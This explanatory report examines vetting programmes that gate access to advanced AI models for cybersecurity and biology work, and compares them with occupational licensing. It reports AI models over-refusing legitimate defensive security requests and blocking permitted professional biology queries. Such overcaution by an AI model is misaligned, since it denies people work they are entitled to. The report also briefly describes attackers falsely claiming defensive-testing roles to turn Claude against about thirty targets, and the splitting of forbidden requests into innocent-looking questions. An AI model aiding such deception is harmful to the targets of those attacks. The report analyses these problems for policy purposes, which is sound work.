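# Who gets excluded when access to powerful AI requires credentials or vetting

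## What is credential-gated AI access, and why do developers use it?

Credential-gated AI access means reserving an AI model, or some of its abilities, for people and organisations that have shown who they are and, often, what they intend to do. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both run such schemes, mostly for cybersecurity work. Typically, the developer sells a general version of its model to anyone, with safeguards (training and filters that refuse, block or reroute risky requests). It then loosens those safeguards for approved users. Sometimes the developer withholds an entire model from the public.

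A gate is a rule that lets only approved users through. A credential is the evidence an applicant shows to pass it, such as a passport, a company registration, a job at a hospital or a record of reporting software flaws. Vetting is a review of the applicant and the intended use, which goes beyond checking that the credentials are valid. A trusted access programme gives vetted users abilities that the developer blocks for everyone else. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page for customers who build on its models, separates the document check from vetting. It describes verification as "one part of access eligibility", so a person whose passport passes may still need separate approval for a particular model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the developer the further task of checking over time that a user's queries match their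 stated purpose.

Price and scarce computing power also keep people from using powerful models, but these barriers are separate from vetting. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a scheme in which the company chose which organisations could use its model Claude Mythos Preview. Once the free credits ran out, the model was priced at $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. A firm that Anthropic had not chosen could not buy access, however rich it was, and a charity on the list might still be unable to afford the model. Universities add another hurdle. Lavinda's *After the Award* (2026) points out that winning an award of AI access and getting the institution's authorisation to use it are separate stages.

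### Why the developer looks at the user

A programmer who suspects that a piece of software has a flaw might paste the code into a model and ask it to confirm the flaw and write a short program that triggers it. A defender needs that program to decide whether to repair the software tonight or next month, while an attacker needs it to break in, and both would type the same request. This is dual-use work, meaning its methods serve both protection and harm. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a shorter example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", and acknowledges that restrictions against misuse have long hindered good-faith work.

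Biology has the same difficulty. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer might ask this, and so might someone trying to alter a virus to evade the immune system. A filter that checks only the text must answer both or refuse both. If it answers such questions, an attacker can also break a forbidden request into ordinary-looking questions and combine the answers.

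Letting users explain themselves has worked badly as a remedy for mistaken refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests that student teams sent to AI models while defending live computer systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of the rest. They also refused 21.8% of requests in which students said they had permission, against 11.6% of those in which they did not. When the researchers reworded prompts to remove the statement of permission, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Part of that fall may be chance, because the reworded prompts had already been refused once. The models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date.

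Users' statements about who they are and what they are doing are hard to trust because anyone can make them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attackers who, the company believes, were sponsored by a Chinese state body. They told Claude that it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing, then used it against roughly thirty targets.

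A developer that wants to tell the defender from the attacker therefore needs evidence from outside the conversation. Wybitul proposes identity checks, institutional affiliations and government certificates. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) similarly argues that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as the model.

*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) also makes a strategic argument for restricting access. It recommends "differential access", which means shaping access so that defenders get strong tools while attackers do not. Developers would promote low-risk abilities widely, manage access to riskier ones, and limit the most dangerous to a few users. In the paper's example of managed access to a high-risk system, critical infrastructure operators and software suppliers get access but small businesses and the general public do not, so the plan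 deliberately excludes some legitimate users.

### Two ways for a gate to go wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an identity system's *false reject rate* as the proportion of truthful identity claims that it incorrectly denies, and its *false accept rate (FAR)* as the proportion of wrongful claims that it incorrectly confirms. AI gates need wider definitions, because an attacker can hold a genuine passport. For an AI gate, false rejection means turning away a legitimate applicant for any reason, such as a missing certificate or a blurred photograph. False acceptance means admitting an applicant who intends harm, even one who gives their real name.

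Suppose 10,000 defenders and ten attackers apply, and the gate rejects 5% of the defenders and nine of the attackers. It has shut out 500 legitimate users to stop nine attackers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one attacker could do with the model and how much the 500 lose without it, and the error rates measure neither. A stricter rule usually means fewer false acceptances and more false rejections. But a rule can add false rejections and nothing else if it tests for something that attackers have as often as defenders do.

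A gate that affects few queries overall can also burden one group heavily. Wybitul estimates that even a crude gate around every question about pathogens would add friction to only 0.85% of queries. But most of those queries presumably come from people who work in biology, and they would run into the gate during a good part of their working day.

### From GPT-2 to Project Glasswing

Developers were choosing their users well before the current programmes. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), but declined to release it. Its reasons, given in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), included fake news, impersonation and spam. OpenAI published a much smaller version at once and a middle-sized one in May, when it also began sharing the larger versions with partners in AI and security research,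 an informal kind of gated access. In August it said that combining gradual release with partner sharing was likely to be a "key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, after nine months of restricted access. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one of its partners had shown that extremist groups could adapt the model to write propaganda.

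Formal identity checks came in April 2025. Singh reported in the newspaper *Business Standard* that OpenAI might require organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using certain upcoming models. The ID had to come from a supported country, it could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and not every organisation would qualify. The stated purpose was to prevent misuse. The research firm Forrester suspected commercial motives as well. Its *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* lists protection against intellectual property theft and better enforcement of usage limits, alongside the ability to trace a dangerous prompt to a real person.

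On 5 February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber with a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. Some users could verify their identity to do higher-risk security work, and teams that wanted a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added higher tiers. The highest gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), some partners had complained that earlier models would not answer dual-use questions.

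Anthropic started with a much smaller group. On 7 April 2026 it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it did not plan to release the model generally. Under Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic put the first group at roughly 50 and added about 150 organisations from more than fifteen countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the new organisations included NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

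In the June announcement, Anthropic also said it expected that "hundreds of thousands" of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools. About 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview, well under one per cent of that number. Anthropic said it limited access because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong and precise enough for a general release.

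A week later, Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class for general use. Within days, the company suspended it for all customers in response to a US government order. By October, Anthropic had a three-tier programme that gave qualifying security professionals fewer blocking filters, and it was moving the Glasswing members into one of the tiers.

RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank, describes the period since 2019 as the consolidation of a business model more than a sudden change. It notes that some people thought the Mythos release was a publicity stunt. That doesn't rule out a real danger, which can also make good advertising. The way developers choose who gets access has changed since 2019. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to a few research partners before releasing it to everyone, whereas the programmes of 2026 have application procedures, tiers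 and no announced end.

### Registration, certification, licensing

Long before AI, economists argued about when anyone should need permission to do something useful. The economist Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, sorted the rules for occupations into three levels of control:

- **Registration** requires people to put their names on an official list. Nobody willing to do so can be refused.
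- **Certification** confirms that a person has certain skills, but leaves everyone else free to do the work. In most American states of Friedman's day anybody could work as an accountant, and only those who had passed a test could use the title "certified public accountant".
- **Licensing** forbids the work to anyone without permission, which depends on some test of competence. A person who practises without a licence risks a fine or jail.

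OpenAI's 2025 identity check most closely resembles registration. It doesn't test skill, and it gives the company a name to attach to a request. Friedman's case for registering gun shops is similar, because after a shooting the police want to know who had access to firearms. But OpenAI's check is stricter than registration, since an applicant without an accepted document fails it.

Certification alone would not stop attackers, because people without the title could still use the model. A certificate can serve as a credential, however, if developers require it for access. In the scheme Wybitul sketches, a biosafety certificate would unlock answers on high-risk biology, so a document issued for laboratory work would also license its holder to use an AI tool. He warns that requiring certificates that do not exist in every country could exclude legitimate researchers, and suggests approving those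 researchers manually in the meantime.

The upper tiers of the cyber programmes work like licensing, because applicants get no access until they prove they are fit to have it. Project Glasswing was stricter in its first months. A licensing board normally admits anyone who passes its test, but Anthropic chose organisations by how much damage an attack on their software could do. For most of the partners, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Under this rule, even a skilled consultant who looks after the computers of three village clinics would not get access.

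Friedman argues that the medical profession limits its numbers partly by turning applicants down, but probably far more by setting standards that discourage young people from ever applying. Requirements for AI access can similarly discourage security researchers from applying, and false rejection rates don't count people who never applied.

### Where the comparison with licensing may fail

Licensing and credential-gated AI access both require permission before use and proof of fitness, which is why research on licensing is relevant to AI. The differences between them affect how much of that research applies.

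A licensing board acts for the state, and its refusal bars the applicant from a whole occupation, whereas a developer can refuse access only to its own model. The applicant may turn to a competitor or to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. Friedman's main complaint about licensing is that practitioners control entry to their own trade and use that control to keep out competitors. An AI company earns money from each customer it admits, which ought to make it more generous than a board whose members are judging potential competitors. But a private company need not give reasons for its decisions. RUSI asks who sets the access tiers, what published criteria they use, and what recourse people have if they are denied access.

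Gated access also differs from professional licensing because it restricts a tool rather than a job. A would-be doctor without a licence loses the career, but a security researcher whom Anthropic turns away can keep working with weaker models or by hand. How much the researcher loses depends on how far the gated model is ahead of the alternatives, and that gap can change within months.

Friedman says most defences of licensing are paternalistic, holding that customers cannot judge a physician or a plumber, so the state must do it for them. He replies that certification would meet nearly all of that concern, since informed customers could then choose for themselves. He takes more seriously the argument that licensing prevents harm to people outside the transaction, as when an incompetent physician's mistreated patient starts an epidemic. The case for restricting access to AI rests almost entirely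 on this second argument. A hospital that loses its records to an attacker never chose the attacker's software, so certification, Friedman's preferred remedy, would not have helped it. The case for requiring permission is therefore stronger for AI than for barbers.

Developers most need to know an applicant's intent, which is harder to test than the competence a physician shows in an examination. No document records intent, so developers use stand-ins such as an employer's name, a professional certificate or a list of past discoveries. Honest people who have none of these look, on paper, much like the people developers want to keep out.

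## What must applicants prove to pass today's gates?

What applicants must prove depends on the developer, the kind of work, and whether they apply alone or through an organisation. An individual who wants Claude's help analysing malicious software can apply to Anthropic with a passport, a phone camera and a paid subscription. A company that wants to test the defences of a power grid needs centrally managed devices and background checks on its staff, and must pass a review in which the US government takes part. Most applicants fall somewhere between these cases.

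### Anthropic's three cybersecurity tiers

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme that the company reorganised into three tiers in October 2026. The lowest, Defense Access, covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply, including independent researchers, volunteers who maintain open-source software and bug bounty hunters, who earn rewards for finding flaws in companies' products. They must have a paid plan, show a physical government photo ID (not a photocopy) and describe their security work. Anthropic may also ask them for a live selfie.

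An organisation applying for Defense Access also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. It must attest that its staff log in with multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. It must replace its API keys, the codes that let its software call the model, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant authentication and stop accepting long-lived keys.

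Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line that Anthropic reserved for its Glasswing partners in the spring. An approved bug bounty hunter can now use it from home, though Pro subscribers have to buy usage credits.

The middle tier, Red Team Access, allows penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission) and the writing of exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Only organisations on an Enterprise plan or the API can apply. They must attest to phishing-resistant authentication, regular key replacement, company-domain accounts, devices under the organisation's control, limits on outbound network traffic, and background checks. The further evidence depends on what kind of organisation is applying:

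- **An in-house red team**, which attacks its own employer's systems to find weak points, needs proof of a wider security programme. A current ISO/IEC 27001 certificate will do, as will a paid bug bounty programme that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test, and show staff certifications, public work or a redacted test report.
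- **A testing firm** needs one item in its own name. This can be a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an international association of incident response teams), authority to issue numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, or a recent CVE credit for finding a flaw.
- **A smaller firm with none of these** must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It also needs a redacted contract or test report, or a client reference, from the past 12 months.

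The small-firm route gives companies without accreditation a way to apply, but it requires four kinds of evidence where the ordinary route requires one. A one-person company could meet the ordinary requirement with a single recent CVE credit in its name. Without that credit, it can't use the small-firm route either, however skilled the owner is, because that route requires two certified testers. Anthropic warns that meeting the listed requirements doesn't guarantee approval, and that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough evidence.

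Approval covers an organisation's own systems by default, so a testing firm that wants to use Claude on clients' systems must also apply for separate permission for each service it offers. In a managed service, the firm's staff operate the model and review everything the client receives. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model themselves.

Specialized Access, the top tier, is for teams that carry out authorised attacks on systemically important infrastructure, such as flight operating systems, power grids and interbank transfers. The organisation must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Running a power company is not enough by itself. Anthropic reviews each of these applications "in collaboration with the US government", but does not explain what officials examine or whether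 they can veto an applicant.

The upper tiers have limited seats, with 75 for Red Team Access and 25 for Specialized Access. On Anthropic's developer platform, every administrator takes up a seat, and an organisation with too many users loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, though high demand has delayed Red Team decisions beyond that target. Specialized Access has no target time. An applicant who requests a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence, and can keep using the general models in the meantime. The option to reapply partly addresses RUSI's question about recourse, but the rules describe no appeal to anyone outside Anthropic.

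### OpenAI's Blue and Red levels

OpenAI now calls its Trusted Access for Cyber programme Daybreak and divides it into two levels. It recommends Daybreak Blue for defensive tasks such as sorting vulnerability reports and analysing malware, and Daybreak Red for authorised security assessments and controlled vulnerability research. Blue users get looser safeguards and fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but normally face the same safeguards as everyone else on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Red loosens the safeguards on those two newer models as well, and gives access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model specialised for security work. GPT-6 Cyber requires a further approval.

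Individuals can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few may hold Red access as exceptions. Anthropic's programme is more generous to independent researchers because it loosens the defensive safeguards on Anthropic's most capable model, while OpenAI loosens them only on models a step behind its newest.

Before individuals can start OpenAI's identity check, they must also have an eligible paid plan and turn on Advanced Account Security, a setting that turns off passwords and login codes sent by email or text. They then need a physical security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. Completing every step doesn't guarantee approval. Existing members had to meet the same conditions by 1 October 2026 to keep their access.

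OpenAI accepts only keys certified under FIDO2, an industry standard for secure login, and only if the secret stored on the key cannot leave it and the key can prove which model it is. A passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager fails this test, as do two key models, the TrustKey T110 and T120. Advanced Account Security is also unavailable on employer-managed accounts, so a security worker at a large company may have to wait for the company to apply.

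Applicants must also meet age and location requirements. OpenAI refuses anyone whose identity check shows that they are under 18, even a teenager who already finds and reports flaws. Applicants whose accounts are outside the regions where OpenAI offers Daybreak cannot get approval. When OpenAI introduced the key rule, it was also tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", according to *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models* from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the key standard.

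OpenAI's support staff cannot override a refusal, grant access or give details of the checks behind the decision, so an applicant wrongly judged ineligible may never learn why. Applicants may try again if the verification system offers another attempt. Staff do help with technical faults, such as a page that won't load or a key that the system doesn't recognise. They also take reports from approved users whose clearly defensive requests are still blocked.

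A technical fault in OpenAI's verification process was large enough to need a public notice. After fixing it, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised, and asked the owners to reapply under the current rules, without promising to restore their access. Some of these people had presumably done everything the company asked the first time.

Organisations follow a different process, described in OpenAI's guide *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. They fill in a form, and the identity-checking company Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself, and decides whether the organisation gets Blue, Red or both. For Red, staff must sign in through a single company-controlled login. By default, an organisation's own software can call GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses approved in advance. The guide gives no target time for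 a decision.

OpenAI says it weighs identity, risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". That last criterion favours organisations whose repairs protect many others over those that only want to protect themselves, much as Anthropic did when it picked its first Glasswing partners. A contract or purchase does not guarantee approval. Daybreak approval covers only internal work, but TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* describes a separate partner programme that lets companies build the models into services for their clients.

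OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access*, its form for organisations, that it expects the extra identification and professional information to reduce the risk of misuse in combination with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse.

### Google's Fairwind Program

Google launched its equivalent on 2 September 2026. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, says priority goes to governments, operators of critical infrastructure such as hospitals and energy networks, and companies whose software many others depend on. They get Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a model for finding and repairing flaws, and CodeMender, a tool that applies the model to their code. Other Google Cloud customers can use CodeMender only with publicly available models.

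Organisations apply to Fairwind, Google DeepMind's program for cybersecurity only, through their Google Cloud account team, so they have to become customers first. *Fairwind Program* says the company checks each organisation's security history and its "record of ethical operations". An approved partner may give access only to its internal security, incident response or penetration testing teams, and must track which employees use the model. Google offers no route for individuals. It promises to respond to "eligible partners who meet our criteria", but doesn't say what it will tell applicants it rejects.

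### The biology programmes

Approval for cybersecurity work does not cover biology. At Anthropic, a biologist must go through the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, Anthropic told biology and chemistry researchers that they would still be limited to its less capable Opus models, because Fable would continue to block professional biology and drug development queries. By then, the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme it was setting up with the US government. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the next pair of models, it limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations for the time being. By November, it was inviting biomedical research organisations to apply to a "recently expanded" programme (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

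*Made with Fable 5.1* describes the intended users as life sciences professionals doing research and development. It has no detailed list of evidence like the one Anthropic gives penetration testers, so a biologist reading it could not tell which documents would be enough.

Anthropic also uses a person's job as a credential in a related offer. In August it opened 10,000 free or discounted places for scientists, but only a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or non-profit institution can register. That person can then add other members of the laboratory. These places make Claude cheaper but do not give access to the blocked biology.

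In biology, OpenAI deals only with organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for proof of identity, affiliation and authority to apply on the organisation's behalf. The research must fit the applicant's "institutional mission". The terms also include attestations about misconduct policies, controls against abuse by insiders, and a named person who oversees use of the programme. The organisation must report suspected misuse within 24 hours and agree to cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim. Government bodies that cannot legally make that promise are exempt from it.

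This programme covers OpenAI's mainline models. OpenAI directs applicants for its most capable biology models to a further scheme, GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes access to less restricted services for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and lists biosafety and security controls among the factors OpenAI considers. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

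### The requirements side by side

The last column shows which legitimate applicants each set of requirements is likely to exclude. Later sections discuss how many there are.

| Programme and level | What the applicant must show | Who it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access, individual | Paid plan, physical government photo ID, selfie if asked, description of security work | People without an accepted document or a means of paying |
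| Anthropic: Defense Access, organisation | Business registration, multi-factor authentication, API keys replaced weekly | Informal volunteer groups with no legal registration |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Six security controls, plus evidence of a security programme, accreditation, discoveries or certified staff | Independent testers, new firms, one-person firms without a CVE credit |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Red Team controls plus single sign-on and managed devices, authority to test critical systems, review involving the US government | Researchers who study such systems without a mandate from an operator |
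| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, individual | Paid plan, Advanced Account Security, approved hardware key, identity check, age 18 or over, supported region | Minors, people in unsupported regions, people who cannot get a suitable key |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue, organisation | Application submitted by an administrator, business check by Persona, suitability review | Staff whose employer will not apply, groups that are not registered businesses |
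| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Separate eligibility, single sign-on; further approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Nearly all individuals, organisations without a central login system |
| Google DeepMind: Fairwind | Google Cloud account, background check on the organisation, internal security team | Individuals, new organisations with no record, small ones with no security staff |
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Professional research and development in the life sciences, vetting | Amateurs, and students working outside a professional setting |
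| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology Research | Affiliation, matching institutional mission, insider-risk controls, promise to cover third-party claims | Independent biologists, community laboratories, young companies without compliance staff |

A hardware key stops a thief from taking over an approved account, but an attacker can buy one as easily as a defender can. A test report or a CVE credit is better evidence because it shows past work that someone else can check, though it is also harder for a newcomer to produce.

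Individuals can enter the cybersecurity programmes only through Defense Access or Daybreak Blue, both of which are for defensive work. An independent security tester has no standard way to apply for the access levels designed for testing.

### What an unverified user lacks

Anthropic's newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, but anyone can use Fable while Mythos requires approval. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so the difference between them is the effect of the gate.

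Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Fable 5.2 blocks high-risk security tasks, such as penetration testing and exploit generation, and most biology research tasks. Older models answer these requests instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The previous version, Fable 5.1, also redirected requests to find flaws in compiled software without its source code. A hospital technician would need this kind of help to check a medical device whose manufacturer won't share its code.

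Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives scores for both versions on one test and for Mythos alone on three others. Opus 5.5, a model from another Anthropic line, is a reference point.

| Test | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific research tasks (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 74.6% | 75.3% | 58.7% |
| Cybersecurity scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | not given | 76.3% | 67.6%, safeguards off |
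| Finding known flaws again (CVE Rediscovery) | not given | 89.6% | 81.3%, safeguards off |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | not given | 85.1% | 82.6%, safeguards off |

The two versions score almost the same on scientific research, with a gap of 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic reported a standard error of about four points when it ran the same test on the previous generation, so the gap could easily be chance. A physicist or climate scientist probably loses nothing by using Fable.

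The gap is larger in coding. Anthropic reported scores of 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a general programming test. When the safeguards were triggered, an older model finished the task, which Anthropic says likely lowered Fable's scores. The filters may also affect some programmers with no interest in security.

The published figures for security and protein design don't show what an unverified user can achieve. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 previously published flaws, roughly 150 more than Opus 5.5. But Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 without the safeguards that the public version has. A fair comparison would use Fable 5.2 as it actually behaves, including its handovers to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic gives no score for that. On the blocked tasks, the true gap is probably wider than the one in the table, because Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5 and has its own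 cyber safeguards.

Reports from users with access suggest that those without it lose a lot. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Firefox maker Mozilla, as saying that Mythos 5.2 "roughly doubled" the flaw-finding results of Mythos 5.1. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Anthropic chose which testimonials to publish, so they may make the model look better than it is.

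In biology, Anthropic had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos 5.1 designed to attach to 12 targets, a first step towards many drugs. Nearly half the designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%. Mythos 5.1 also made seven open-source biology programs run up to 2.5 times faster, work that Anthropic says normally takes engineers weeks and is often too expensive for academic laboratories. A university group outside the programme could use the faster versions if Anthropic published them as planned, but could not use Mythos to speed up its own software.

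In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. An earlier change helped the general public, such as a parent asking about a child's rash, more than professionals such as virologists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the change cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, with virology and toxicology still barred. Anthropic specifies that the cut applied to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine.

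One route to Mythos avoids individual vetting. Since August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan have been able to run the current Mythos model through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. Pogorelec confirms that customers outside the Cyber Verification Program can use Mythos 5.2 this way. They get scans and patches rather than free use of the model, which makes misuse harder. This suits a company that can pay for an Enterprise plan and has its own code to protect, but it doesn't help a freelance tester.

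### How many applicants fail?

The programme rules and launch announcements from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give no figures for applications, approvals or refusals, though the companies have published participant counts. Fairwind has more than 650 partners, according to Flynn, and Project Glasswing expanded to roughly 200 in June (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*).

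The number of participants doesn't show how strict a gate is without the number of applicants. Google turned away about 50 organisations from Fairwind if 700 applied, but nine in ten if 6,500 did. Nobody outside the company can tell which number is closer, or whether small firms fail more often than large ones.

Refusal figures would need careful interpretation even if the companies released them. A firm that Anthropic rejects twice and then accepts could count as two refusals or as one approval. A team that asks for Red Team Access and receives Defense Access has partly succeeded. An individual who gives up because they don't have a hardware key might be missing from the figures, as people who never apply would be.

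## Does requiring a licence reduce entry and raise prices?

Licensing boards, like AI developers, cannot count the people who never apply. Economists instead compare places that require a licence for a job with places that don't. Any shortfall in workers where a licence is required includes both people who failed to get one and people who never tried. These comparisons generally find fewer workers and higher prices under licensing. There is much less evidence that customers get better work, although early laws on midwives are an important exception.

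### How a licence changes a market

A licence adds requirements for entry, such as fees, exams and months of training, so fewer people offer the service at any given price. It may also improve the service, in which case customers will pay more for it.

In an invented market for home electrical repairs, customers want Q = 200 − 2P jobs a month at a price of P dollars, and electricians offer Q = 2P. The two quantities match at $50, with 100 jobs. If the state requires a licence that costs electricians $10 per job, once they spread the cost of training over their work, they behave as if the price were $10 lower and offer 2(P − 10) jobs. The price rises to $55 and the number of jobs falls to 90. If the training also makes repairs better, so that customers will pay $4 more for each one, demand becomes 200 − 2(P − 4). The price then rises to $57 and the number of jobs rises to 94.

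More generally, if the licence costs c per job and adds v to what customers will pay, the price is 50 + (c + v)/2 and the quantity is 100 + v − c. Higher costs and higher quality both raise the price, so it rises whether the licence is wasteful or valuable. The quantity falls only when c is larger than v, so a fall suggests that the licence costs more than the improvement is worth to customers.

| Hypothetical case | Price | Jobs | Price minus added quality | Price minus licence cost | Total surplus |
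|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No licence | $50 | 100 | $50 | $50 | $5,000 |
| Cost of $10, no quality gain | $55 | 90 | $55 | $45 | $4,050 |
| Cost of $10, quality gain of $4 | $57 | 94 | $53 | $47 | $4,418 |
| Cost of $10, quality gain of $16 | $63 | 106 | $47 | $53 | $5,618 |

Total surplus is the difference between what the jobs are worth to customers and what they cost electricians to provide. With a quality gain of $4, customers pay $7 more for a repair that is worth $4 more to them, so they lose $3 a job. Electricians receive $7 more but spend $10 more, so they also lose $3. With a gain of $16, customers and electricians are both better off and the market grows.

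This reasoning assumes that customers can recognise better work and that nobody outside the transaction gains or loses from it. It also assumes that the entry cost uses up something real, such as a trainee's time. If the $10 were simply a fee, the state could spend it on something else.

### How many people stay out

Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, estimated that licensing reduces the supply of labour in an occupation by 17–27% on average. They used a boundary discontinuity design, which looks for a sudden change at a state border, because states differ in many ways besides their licensing laws and a simple comparison of two states could mislead. Local economies on either side of a border are usually similar, but the laws differ. Some workers put off by a licence may take the same job across the border, so the difference between the two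 sides could overstate how many people left the occupation altogether.

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared occupations across the country using the US government's monthly household survey for 2015–2018, with data on 624,723 workers in 483 occupations. They calculated the share of workers in each occupation in each state who held a government licence, then examined what happened where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants, but neighbouring Wisconsin does not. The main analysis left out occupations that every state licenses, such as physicians and lawyers, because they have no unlicensed state for comparison.

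Moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed reduced employment by 29% in the preferred estimate. It also raised average wages by 15% and weekly hours per worker by 3%.

The direction of the employment effect is more certain than its size. Two other methods gave falls of around 25%. When Kleiner and Soltas compared only states in the same region, the fall was about 19%. When they compared only similar occupations within a state, the fall was about 8% and could have been due to chance. Many people also misreport whether they have a licence. For example, only 65.9% of workers classed as licensed practical or vocational nurses said they held one. Kleiner and Soltas concluded that survey errors probably make their estimates somewhat too large.

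The burden of entry requirements falls most heavily on people who have just started work or don't expect to stay. Licensing delayed entry into an occupation by about 1.1 years but added only 0.4 years of formal schooling. Much of the delay presumably comes from training not recorded as education in the survey, such as apprenticeships. Employment fell by 48% among workers aged 25 or younger.

Kleiner and Soltas also divided workers into four groups by how often people with similar personal characteristics changed occupation. In the most mobile group, where about one in five switched each year, licensing cut employment by 51%. In the two least mobile groups, it had essentially no effect. Someone who wants to try electrical work for two years may be just as capable as someone who plans to do it for thirty, but has far fewer jobs over which to spread the cost of training. Race, income and immigration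 status also affect who can bear that cost.

People already in an occupation often avoid the requirements of a new licence because the state may exempt them, leaving only later entrants to meet them. Kleiner and Soltas note that this is consistent with established workers' frequent support for licensing, even though licensing makes workers as a group worse off in their model.

### Higher prices, with little sign of better service

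Licensing rules can also limit what a qualified person may do. For example, some US states let nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) perform tasks alone that other states require a doctor to supervise. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) used insurance claims to compare the two kinds of rules. It found that stricter rules raised the price of a routine child check-up by 3–16%, with no evidence of a difference in outcomes that might reflect quality or safety.

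They also found that nurse practitioners earned more where they could work more independently, while physicians earned less. Physicians therefore have a financial reason to favour strict supervision of nurse practitioners, whether or not they think it makes care safer.

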